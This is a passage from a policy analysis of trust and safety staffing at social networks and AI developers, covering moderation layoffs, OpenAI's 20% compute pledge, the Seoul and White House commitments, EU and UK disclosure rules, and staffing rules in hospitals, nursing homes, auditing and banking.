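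In November 2026 several Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had badly affected content review staff. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Employees said AI moderation missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts it should have left alone. Users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

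Meta's reply contained the only measurements in the dispute. Meta reported that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing the rules, and found 10% more violations. Meta ran the tests itself and chose what to publish. The employees have jobs at stake and mostly see the cases that go wrong.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose that 90% of decisions concern languages the AI handles well and 10% concern languages it handles badly, and that human reviewers make mistakes equally often in both groups. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in the first group and 50% more in the second, total mistakes fall by 13%. Meta could then truthfully report an improvement even though moderation got much worse for 10% of decisions. Results by language would show whether this happened.

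Automation means fewer people have to watch abuse all day. This is a clear benefit that error rates don't measure, even if some moderators would have preferred to keep the work. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's point that people object when moderators are traumatised by what they have to watch, and object again when those moderators lose their jobs to a machine.

TikTok has cut its moderation staff in many countries, but public reports cover the job losses more than their effects. In July 2026 it reduced its trust and safety team for the second year in a row, cutting jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. It did not say how many people in Singapore were affected, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In August it was cutting 250 American jobs and preparing to close its Nashville office. TikTok called this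 a reorganisation for efficiency that would keep users safe, according to the French site Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). Dismissed moderators were still fighting the company's switch to AI in November, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

TikTok's cuts in Dublin show how a net figure can understate the number of existing jobs lost. The Irish Times' *TikTok eyes 300 redundancies in Dublin* (2026) first reported the planned cuts on July 1. The newspaper's *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company was offering redundancy terms and promising 320 new posts, with about 300 workers to go overall. If 300 is the loss after counting the new posts, about 620 existing jobs were being cut. The new staff might have useful skills, but they would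 not have the same experience.

The journalist Dan Israel reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) that TikTok and Meta were relocating part of their activity while cutting hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain. A job that moves from Dublin to a contractor in a cheaper country looks like a cut in Irish figures, even if someone still does the work.

### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

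Five claims about the effects of cutting staff recur in this history. The evidence for them varies, and some apply more strongly to AI developers than to social networks, while others apply less.

**When a company cuts reviewers, it loses coverage of smaller languages.** Meta's employees support this claim, though the company has published no figures by language that would confirm it. Coverage is especially vulnerable when only two or three people on a moderation team read a given language. AI developers depend less on such people for first screening, because their classifiers are language models that can read many languages, but they still need someone who can check whether the classifier is right. Keeping one such person on duty at all hours for each of 20 languages would take about 84 full-time staff. No developer is likely to pay for that, and translation software will handle most cases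 well enough. The claim therefore applies to AI developers mainly in hard cases, especially threats, where the decision to call the police can depend on a joke or a bit of slang.

**Companies lose expertise that they cannot quickly replace.** The clearest example is X, which lost 80% of its safety engineers, although nobody has measured the effect. The risk is greater for AI developers, because their analysts are specialists and the people who maintain their screening software have to keep up with users trying to evade it. An AI developer that loses its only expert on nerve agents may search for months for a replacement, while a social network can train 50 new general moderators in weeks. AI coding tools should let fewer engineers maintain more software, but they don't help decide what the software should look for.

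**Having fewer staff slows escalations and appeals much more than ordinary enforcement.** The social media record offers only limited support for a general slowdown. YouTube removed videos quickly with few reviewers because it stopped waiting for their review, and it protected its appeals process by giving it more resources. Meta's employees describe users struggling to reach anyone who can help, which is evidence of delay but doesn't measure it. At an AI developer, a classifier can block a request for malware in seconds however many people work there. Delay becomes dangerous once a case needs judgement, and waiting times rise steeply when reviewers are nearly always busy. A developer could protect urgent cases by giving them their own staff, but everyone else would wait longer.

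**Outside researchers lose access.** X cut off Hickey and colleagues' access to its data during their study, so for 2023 they used a baseline sample of five minutes a day instead of 25. X could have restricted data access without cutting staff, but the departure of most of its public policy employees and the closure of the council of outside experts that advised it on moderation probably left researchers with fewer people to complain to.

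Outside researchers have less access to data from AI developers than from social networks. Because chats are private, researchers depend on what a company's investigators choose to publish and on an employee answering when they report a weakness. Both jobs may fall to a handful of employees. If they left, outsiders would lose much of what they now learn about misuse, and they would have no sample of public posts to check whether things had got worse. The lesson about losing outside access therefore applies more strongly to AI developers than to social networks, although X's staffing cuts did not clearly cause the loss of access there.

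**Safety spending is easy to cut because it brings in no money.** Meta's spending is consistent with this. It rose from about $5 billion in 2021 to about $6 billion in 2022, then fell back to $5 billion in 2023, a year in which the company cut jobs generally. The budget cut of about a sixth did not show in the headcount, as Meta still reported around 40,000 people in safety and security. The budget was large enough to be worth cutting, at 3.7% of Meta's revenue in 2023.

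An AI developer would save much less than Meta by cutting safety staff, since even OpenAI's safety payroll is probably small next to the billions Meta hopes to save. But AI developers may be quicker to believe that software can replace these staff, since they make the software. They are also growing so fast that they could become understaffed without laying anyone off, in which case there would be no layoffs for newspapers to report.

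## Resource commitments in company pledges and in law

Some governments, researchers and companies have tried to guard against understaffing in advance, with promises or rules about the people, money or computing power that go into safety. These headcount-style commitments come in four kinds:

| Kind | What the company owes | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | A stated percentage of its computing power or budget | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power |
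| Adequacy clause | "Sufficient" or "appropriate" resources, with no number | The Seoul commitments of 2024 |
| Disclosure | Published figures, however high or low | The EU's Digital Services Act |
| Named post or team | A person or group responsible for the work | The White House commitments of 2023 |

None of the examples sets a minimum number of people for handling misuse.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share of resources on July 5, 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company would devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the team and hoped to solve the core technical problems within the same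 four years.

The pledge did not cover trust and safety. OpenAI described the team as an addition to its existing work on misuse, disinformation and other harms, and did not promise a percentage for that work.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

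They described how the shortage came about. OpenAI's leaders divided computing power among teams at quarterly meetings, and researchers could ask for more between meetings. The leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, although its share was far below the pledged 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in some of the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

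Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings, and they lead to very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year after that:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the company's total in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
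| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.8% |
| Whole company, for comparison | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | |

The capacity figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the words "secured to date", which tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. On every reading of the pledge, the team would have had at most 2.5% of the company's capacity in the fourth year. A reader who took the headline to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for four years would have expected 160 units that year, at least eight times what the pledge required.

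The wording also makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. When the team ended after ten months, OpenAI would have owed it about 17 units on the most generous reading in the table and fewer than two on the least generous. Kahn's sources did not give the percentage that the team received. The pledge was also to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that, after the resignations, the company presented the change as folding the researchers into its wider research arm. OpenAI could argue that work elsewhere in the company counts towards the 20%, and that it has until July 2027 to deliver the rest.

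That would be a weak defence without supporting figures, and OpenAI is not known to have published any. It didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with their employer, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". There is strong evidence that the team was starved of computing power, and somewhat weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its promise.

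Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Another said the team had faced it from the start, and both accounts could be true. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its allocation. Once he lost that influence, the team apparently had little leverage from the public pledge. The executives who divided up the chips each quarter were free to ignore the pledge because no outsider had the right to see the allocation.

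### A third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a larger proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published on May 20, 2024, three days after Leike's resignation. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

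Their list of research problems is broader than OpenAI's pledge and includes some work on misuse, such as tools to detect influence operations, biological threats and cyberattacks made with AI. Inventing a better classifier would probably count towards the one-third target, but using it to review accounts probably would not, because that is day-to-day operations rather than research. A company could therefore meet the target and still have too few people to answer appeals.

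No frontier developer is known to have adopted the one-third target. The trade-offs of meeting it would depend on where the money or computing power came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its computing power among safety research, serving customers and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the model's starting case, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and serving customers 45%, so safety gets about 9% of the computing power used for research.

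Raising that to a third without taking anything from customers would give safety research about 18% of the total and leave about 37% for capability research. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it, so the slowdown is:

relative speed = √(new capability share ÷ old capability share) = √(36.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.86

Losing more than a quarter of its computing power would slow capability research by only about 14%. That may still be more than a company in a close race would give up voluntarily.

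The developer could instead take the computing power from customers, who would get slower or scarcer service while capability research continued at full speed. Gan finds that this sacrifices less if customers can use the freed computing power as soon as the race to build more capable models ends. If they cannot, some of the computing power should come from capability research as well. The model's results depend on its assumptions about danger. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, moving customers' computing power to safety early on reduces it to 51%. Gan presents the 75% figure as a judgement, not an estimate from data.

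In the model, safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. By that reasoning, if OpenAI had planned to leave most of its 20% until the fourth year, that schedule would have been worse than splitting the same amount evenly across the years.

Gan also finds that fixing a constant share has little downside, even before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless safety work also makes models more capable. In practice it often does. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and makes it a better product. If a developer uses 6% of its research computing for pure safety work and 30% for work that serves both purposes, it can report either 6% or 36%, and only the second figure meets the one-third target. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that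 telling safety research from capability research is harder.

Newer proposals would make the fixed share a legal rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could require companies to use one percentage of their computing power for outside customers and another for safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by the same group, would instead cap capability research, for example at 15%. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so a developer could not avoid the cap by citing a training run's safety benefits. The developer could still misdescribe the run, and Larsen and Dean admit there would be many borderline cases.

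### "Sufficient" resources

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess severe risks, set limits on the risks they would accept and explain how they would stay within them. They also promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to this work. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

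The promise of sufficient resources is an adequacy clause, which requires a company to provide enough without specifying an amount. Such a clause can fit a company of any size and doesn't become outdated when software takes over part of the work, but each company decides for itself what is sufficient. If xAI has a safety team of two or three people, as reported, most outsiders would consider that insufficient for a frontier developer. xAI could reply that all its engineers share the work, and the clause provides no standard for resolving the disagreement.

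The Seoul text does not assign an outside body to check compliance. The companies agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, including the one on resources, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company could probably argue that disclosing the size of its safety team would reveal something about its plans to competitors, although Meta and TikTok gave their totals to the US Senate without obvious harm.

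Companies report on procedures. In July 2026, Anthropic updated its public account of how it meets the Seoul commitments and other voluntary ones. The sections on risk assessment and monitoring after release describe evaluations, outside testers, bug bounties and ways for employees to raise concerns, but don't mention the staff numbers or budget behind them. Anthropic is evidently willing to publish spending figures when they reflect well on it, since the same account lists a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and an initial $150 million for a fellowship programme.

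The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more detailed clause on adequate resources. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees that senior management will oversee the resources given to the people responsible for severe risks. These resources must be appropriate to the risks and include staff, money, computing power and access to information. A company that hired 20 experts but refused them the computing power they need would not meet this commitment. Kahn's sources described roughly that situation at OpenAI.

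The code is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act, so it can ask a signatory what it considers appropriate and why. The chapter is mainly about catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so it does little for investigators who work on romance scams.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, recommends in its codes under the Online Safety Act that large or particularly risky services give their moderation teams enough resources to apply the company's own content policies and meet its own performance targets. It also recommends that they allow for sudden surges in harmful material and for the languages their British users speak. Companies may comply with the act in other ways, but Ofcom can fine those that break it.

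If resources are tied to targets, the regulator can check whether a company meets them. A company that plans to answer urgent reports within an hour but takes a day either has too few people or uses them badly.

A pledge to employ enough reviewers to meet a wait-time target is weak because the company chooses the target. For example, if each reviewer has a separate queue of five-minute cases, reviewers can be busy 90% of the time when the target is an average wait of 45 minutes, but only 50% of the time when it is five minutes. The shorter target therefore requires 1.8 times as many reviewers for the same cases. A company that wants a smaller team can choose the longer target and still truthfully report that it has all the staff its target requires.

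Ofcom wrote the codes for search engines and for services where users see one another's posts, so they fit a shared image feed better than a private conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI's moderation page links to a separate explanation of how the company complies with the British act, so OpenAI accepts that the law covers at least some of its services.

### Publishing the numbers

A disclosure rule lets a company choose its staffing level but requires it to report that level. Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act imposes such a rule on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year, they must publicly report the human resources they devote to content moderation, broken down by official EU language, and the qualifications and training of the staff.

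A breakdown by language helps reveal one of the least visible effects of staff cuts, the loss of reviewers for less widely spoken languages. If a platform's Estonian team falls from four people to one, a worldwide total in the tens of thousands will hardly change, but the Estonian figure will fall by three-quarters. Companies can also produce this count. Meta could not give the Senate a headcount for its child safety work, but an employer normally knows which languages its reviewers read.

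However, the language figures are easy to misread. If 100 reviewers each handle two languages, adding up the figures for each language gives 200 people. A platform may also need few speakers of a language because hardly any of its users post in it, or because its software handles that language well. The figures are most useful for tracking one platform over time, provided it doesn't change how it counts reviewers.

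Whether ChatGPT must publish such figures depends on how the European Commission classifies it. With 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, it is almost certainly large enough to be designated "very large". Article 42 requires the staffing breakdown from very large platforms but not from very large search engines, and ChatGPT has features of both. OpenAI describes a search function that links to websites and an Explore feed that ranks users' published content partly by likes. Private chats, where most misuse takes place, resemble neither. If the Commission treated only the search function as very large, OpenAI could face the law's strictest duties on assessing risk without having to publish how many moderators it has.

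OpenAI's moderation page, last updated in May 2026, has sections on British, Australian and Brazilian law but none on the EU's Digital Services Act. The page mentions human review but does not give the number of reviewers.

AI developers have begun to disclose how they allocate computing power. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for developers, including how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

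That is less than a fifth of what Bengio and colleagues asked for, although they were writing about budgets, which also pay for people. The figure also shows how Anthropic divided its research effort for only one week in July. If Anthropic had finished a training run that used a third of its research computing, the safety share would have risen from 6% to 9% without any more safety work. The figure probably leaves out the classifiers that screen customers' conversations, since they are part of running the service and not research. It provides very little information about Anthropic's Safeguards team.

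Larsen and Dean propose a fuller version, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the type of chip and the hours.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one.
3. AI systems and people sort the jobs into categories, and the company estimates how much of its capacity sat idle.
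4. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

Larsen and Dean's categories for computing use include a separate line for safeguard classifiers that check for misuse. This would be valuable because companies currently report neither the computing cost of screening nor the payroll of their safety staff, and the computing cost may be larger. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, a developer uses 4% of its computing power for classifiers and 19% for serving customers. After it shifts away from capability research, those shares rise to 11% and 51%.

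In this example, the computing power used for classifiers grows roughly in proportion to the computing power used to serve customers, because every additional conversation needs screening. The additional conversations would also produce more flagged accounts, appeals and threats for people to judge. A policy that moves computing power to customers to improve safety could therefore overload the trust and safety team unless the company also hires more staff. Disclosing chip hours would not reveal this problem.

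An auditor would be more useful for catching deliberate lies than for settling borderline cases. Logs can show that a job ran for 10,000 hours, but somebody has to decide whether an experiment on making models more honest counts as safety research. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations, give them about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor its measurements. If they can also object publicly to how the company classifies its work, its next figure will be more trustworthy than the 6%.

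### Naming a team

In July 2023, the same month as OpenAI's 20% pledge, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In one passage, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The passage included no staffing number and no definition of "empowering". The White House set up no system for monitoring whether the companies kept their commitments.

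In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave the 16 companies one point or none on each. Two researchers separately scored every case and agreed on 75.6% of cases, and the whole group discussed the rest. They used only material the companies had published by December 31, 2024.

To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer that scored 36.7% overall, earned it, compared with an average of between eight and nine companies per indicator. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score at 83.3%, and Anthropic, which scored 80%, did not earn the point.

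The result is limited evidence of neglect, because a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient document, and the companies had never promised to publish one on this subject. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their misuse teams in more detail in 2025, after the cutoff, and might well earn the point today even if they have hired no one since.

A point also doesn't prove that a team is strong. Google and Inflection earned theirs because their trust and safety staff assess models before launch and may use a full range of tools to block malicious users, which suggests authority rather than adequate staffing. A description of a team's powers can also stay on a company's website long after most employees have left. Inflection earned its point even though Microsoft had hired most of its employees in March 2024, nine months before the cutoff.

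Wang and colleagues doubted that commitments as vague as this one are meaningful. They recommended that future commitments state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, allow for differences between companies, and include public reports, for example six months after signing. The advice to allow for differences suits trust and safety, because a rule written for ChatGPT would make little sense for a developer that only releases open-weight models and has few accounts to review.

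On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out voluntary safety practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Four of the six were also among the first companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023.

State laws also focus more on responsibility than on resources. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance for implementing it. The law sets no staffing level or budget. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply. New York's legislature went slightly further in June 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that required developers' safety plans to designate senior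 staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Naming a senior person gives a regulator someone to question and makes it harder for everyone in a company to assume that a problem belongs to somebody else. This is also easy to comply with, because the same executive could be responsible for 200 people or for none, and a company can keep the title while moving the staff elsewhere. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness in July 2026, shortly before the dispute over whether the Preparedness team still existed.

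## How staffing rules have worked in hospitals, auditing and banking

There is no direct evidence of what a minimum number of staff working on misuse would achieve at an AI developer, but other fields have longer experience with staffing rules. In Queensland, Australia, deaths fell in hospitals that had to provide a minimum number of nurses per patient. American nursing homes reported more staff than their payrolls showed. The US audit regulator adopted staffing measures and withdrew them within three months. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties after it held down spending on detecting money laundering, a job much like reviewing flagged chatbot accounts.

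### Nurse ratios in Queensland

On July 1, 2016, Queensland introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 27 public hospitals. On general adult medical and surgical wards, a nurse could have no more than four patients on average during the day and seven at night.

*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but did not have to meet the ratios. The study linked hospital records to death records for 231,902 patients before the change and 257,253 patients two years after it.

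| Change between 2016 and 2018 | 27 hospitals with ratios | 28 comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower | 7% higher (not statistically significant) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | Unchanged | 6% higher |

The odds of death at the 27 hospitals were about 17% lower than if they had followed the same trend as the others, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 26%. This rough estimate comes from dividing the change in the odds at the 27 hospitals by the change at the others. Hospital stays became shorter in both groups, but by 5% more where the ratios applied. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a slide presentation of the results, estimates that the ratios prevented 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital.

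The comparison group makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after count, because a mild flu season or a new drug would have helped both groups. But the state did not choose the 27 hospitals at random. The staffing figures are weaker than the death figures because they come from surveys, which 32% of nurses answered before the change and 27% after it. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies for a reliable estimate. Queensland's health department, which introduced the ratios, paid for part of the research.

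McHugh and colleagues also checked whether staffing explained the results. Among the 36 hospitals, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21, mostly because of changes at hospitals with ratios. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. At that rate, an 11% fall in the odds would take about 1.6 fewer patients per nurse, so the hospitals may have improved in other ways too. The 7% estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1% to 14%.

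Other studies also link lower nurse staffing to more deaths. Before Queensland introduced its ratios, each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of death. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, a study of 626,313 admissions at four English hospital trusts, compared each ward's staffing with its own average. Patients' risk of death rose by 8% for each day early in their stay when their ward had fewer registered nurses than usual. This method removes the differences between good and bad hospitals, but a ward may also be short of nurses on days when other things are going wrong, which could explain some of the deaths.

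A staffing ratio has no effect if hospitals ignore it. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

### What payrolls revealed about nursing homes

An adequacy clause in a 1987 law requires American nursing homes to employ sufficient staff to give residents the care they need. Petterson, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* that sufficiency is still difficult to define, measure and enforce. Inspectors do sometimes enforce the clause, however. Between 2014 and 2018, they cited one home in eight for having too few nurses, according to KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'*.

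The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, also publishes star ratings that include staffing. Until 2018 it based the staffing part on what each home reported for the two weeks before its annual inspection, and nobody verified the reports. CMS then switched to daily payroll records. KFF Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%.

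Payroll hours were lower than self-reported hours for every type of nursing staff and every type of owner. CMS warned against comparing the two sets of figures, because they covered different periods and counted nurses' hours differently. An industry representative likened the comparison to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But different counting rules cannot explain why staffing changed around inspections. In 2019, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski analysed a year of payroll data and found that staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during the inspection week and then dropped (HealthDay, 2019).

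The daily records also showed shortages that an average would hide. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), 54% of homes met the staffing level CMS expected for their residents on fewer than a fifth of days. Staffing fell sharply at weekends, although residents need as much help with dressing and eating then as on weekdays.

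Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured the inspection effect more precisely in more than 15,000 nursing homes. They compared days near an inspection with ordinary days at the same home, allowing for the month and the day of the week. At the peak, nurses worked 8.0% more hours. The staff as a whole worked 5.9% more, which is nearly 24 extra hours, or three shifts, at an average home. The increase disappeared the day after the inspectors left.

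Homes also improved their ratios by having fewer residents. New admissions fell by 9% on the peak day, and temporary discharges, mostly of people who went to a hospital and later returned to the same home, rose by 4%. An AI developer could similarly reduce each reviewer's caseload during an audit by making its classifiers less sensitive for a week.

Inspections were still useful. Chen and Dillender found that a stay in a home with an above-average inspection rating reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. They used how far patients lived from highly rated and poorly rated facilities to allow for the possibility that healthier people choose better homes. If most homes make themselves look better for inspections by a similar amount, inspectors can still tell which are better, but they will overestimate how good all of them are. That is a serious problem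 for a rule with a fixed minimum, because compliance depends on a home's absolute level, not its rank.

Publishing the ratings seems to have increased both real staffing and gaming. Huang and Hirth found that after the star system began, staffing on ordinary days rose, and the extra staffing on inspection days rose from 5.0% to 7.9%.

Payroll records make it harder for nursing homes to fake good staffing because they cover the whole year, so a home has to pay people every day to look well staffed every day. CMS audits the data and gives its lowest staffing rating to homes that submit false information. KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns* reported that CMS also cut the staffing ratings of almost 1,400 homes that had too few registered nurses or could not prove they had enough.

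Even accurate payroll data can mislead if a measure is poorly defined. When CMS calculates staff turnover in nursing homes, it leaves out anyone who worked fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. CMS wanted to exclude people who only occasionally cover a shift, but the rule also excludes new employees who quit within weeks. Petterson and colleagues found that the rule omitted 45% of nursing hires by 2022–2023. When they counted everyone and sorted the homes into ten equal groups by turnover, only 30% of homes stayed in the same group. The fuller count did not predict quality of care any better, so it is not obvious which definition is right.

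In May 2024 CMS went further and set national minimums. Each nursing home would need a registered nurse on site at all hours and 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. A home with 100 residents would have had to fill about 44 eight-hour shifts a day. Two federal courts struck down the main provisions, and in July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) then abolished them.

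By then CMS, under a new administration, had come to see the minimums as "one-size-fits-all". Rural and tribal homes had warned that they could not find enough nurses and might close. These objections are about the supply of nurses and do not contradict the evidence that more nurses help. A minimum can harm the people it is meant to protect if an employer cannot hire enough staff and shuts down. CMS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many homes would have closed.

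### The audit metrics that never took effect

Investors rely on audit firms to check whether companies' accounts are correct but cannot watch them work, just as ChatGPT's users cannot watch OpenAI's investigators. On November 21, 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, adopted a rule that would have made firms publish eight kinds of figures about their audits of larger listed companies.

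Most of them concerned staff. One was workload, which PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) defines as the average number of hours that senior staff work per week, reported for each quarter. The hours include all clients, training and administration, so a firm could not make a partner look unhurried by counting only one client. The other staffing figures were:

- the hours of partners and managers compared with those of junior staff
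- hours of training
- years of experience in auditing
- years of experience in the client's industry
- how many senior people stayed at the firm

Firms would also have reported how much of the work they did before the client's financial year ended. The last figure, which measured results, was how often clients had to correct accounts the firm had audited. Firms would have reported most of the figures for each audit as well as for the whole firm, which is far more detail than any AI developer publishes about its safety staff.

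The PCAOB argued that voluntary disclosure had failed. Many large firms already published some figures, but each used its own definitions and could drop a figure at any time. The board expected the new figures to be most useful for spotting outliers, such as an audit team with a much heavier workload than its peers. It did not call them indicators of audit quality, because nobody can directly measure care and scepticism, which are among the most important parts of an audit.

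The workload figure is also limited because it averages hours over the whole quarter. A manager who works 41 hours a week for ten weeks and 80 hours a week for the last three has a reported average of 50 hours, the same as a colleague who works 50 hours every week. The average doesn't show the three 80-hour weeks, when the manager is exhausted and most likely to make a mistake.

Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member who cautiously supported the original proposal in April 2024, worried that collecting data for some metrics would distract auditors from auditing. CAQ (2024), an analysis by the Center for Audit Quality, a group linked to the audit firms, gives the example of the time senior staff spend on the riskiest parts of an audit. The PCAOB later dropped its proposed metric on hours spent on risk areas. It cut the total number of metrics from 11 to eight and gave smaller firms an extra year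 to comply, according to its announcement (PCAOB, 2024).

These changes did not satisfy the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, which warned that the rule could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). Other critics doubted that anyone would use the figures. The PCAOB replied that people had said the same when it began publishing the names of the partners in charge of audits, and that users searched its database of those names more than 333,000 times in 2023.

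The rule needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose leadership changed when Donald Trump returned to office. The PCAOB withdrew it on February 11, 2025, according to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that the board had discussed it with the SEC and wanted any final version to have the commission's support. The AICPA called the decision to withdraw it "the right one". Investor advocates had wanted such figures for years, but no firm had reported any before the withdrawal.

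The withdrawal is evidence about politics, not about whether the metrics work, because firms would have started reporting in 2028 at the earliest and no one could yet observe the promised benefits or the feared costs. The PCAOB's definitions are still the most useful part of the episode for AI developers because they show that a regulator can describe skilled staff by workload, experience and turnover rather than just headcount.

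### TD Bank's flat budget

Banks have to look for customers who launder money. Software flags suspicious transactions, and staff review the alerts, investigate the serious ones and report them to the authorities. Trust and safety teams at AI developers do nearly the same thing with conversations. In both jobs, almost all customers are innocent, the guilty try to look ordinary, and the company earns money from the people it is supposed to catch.

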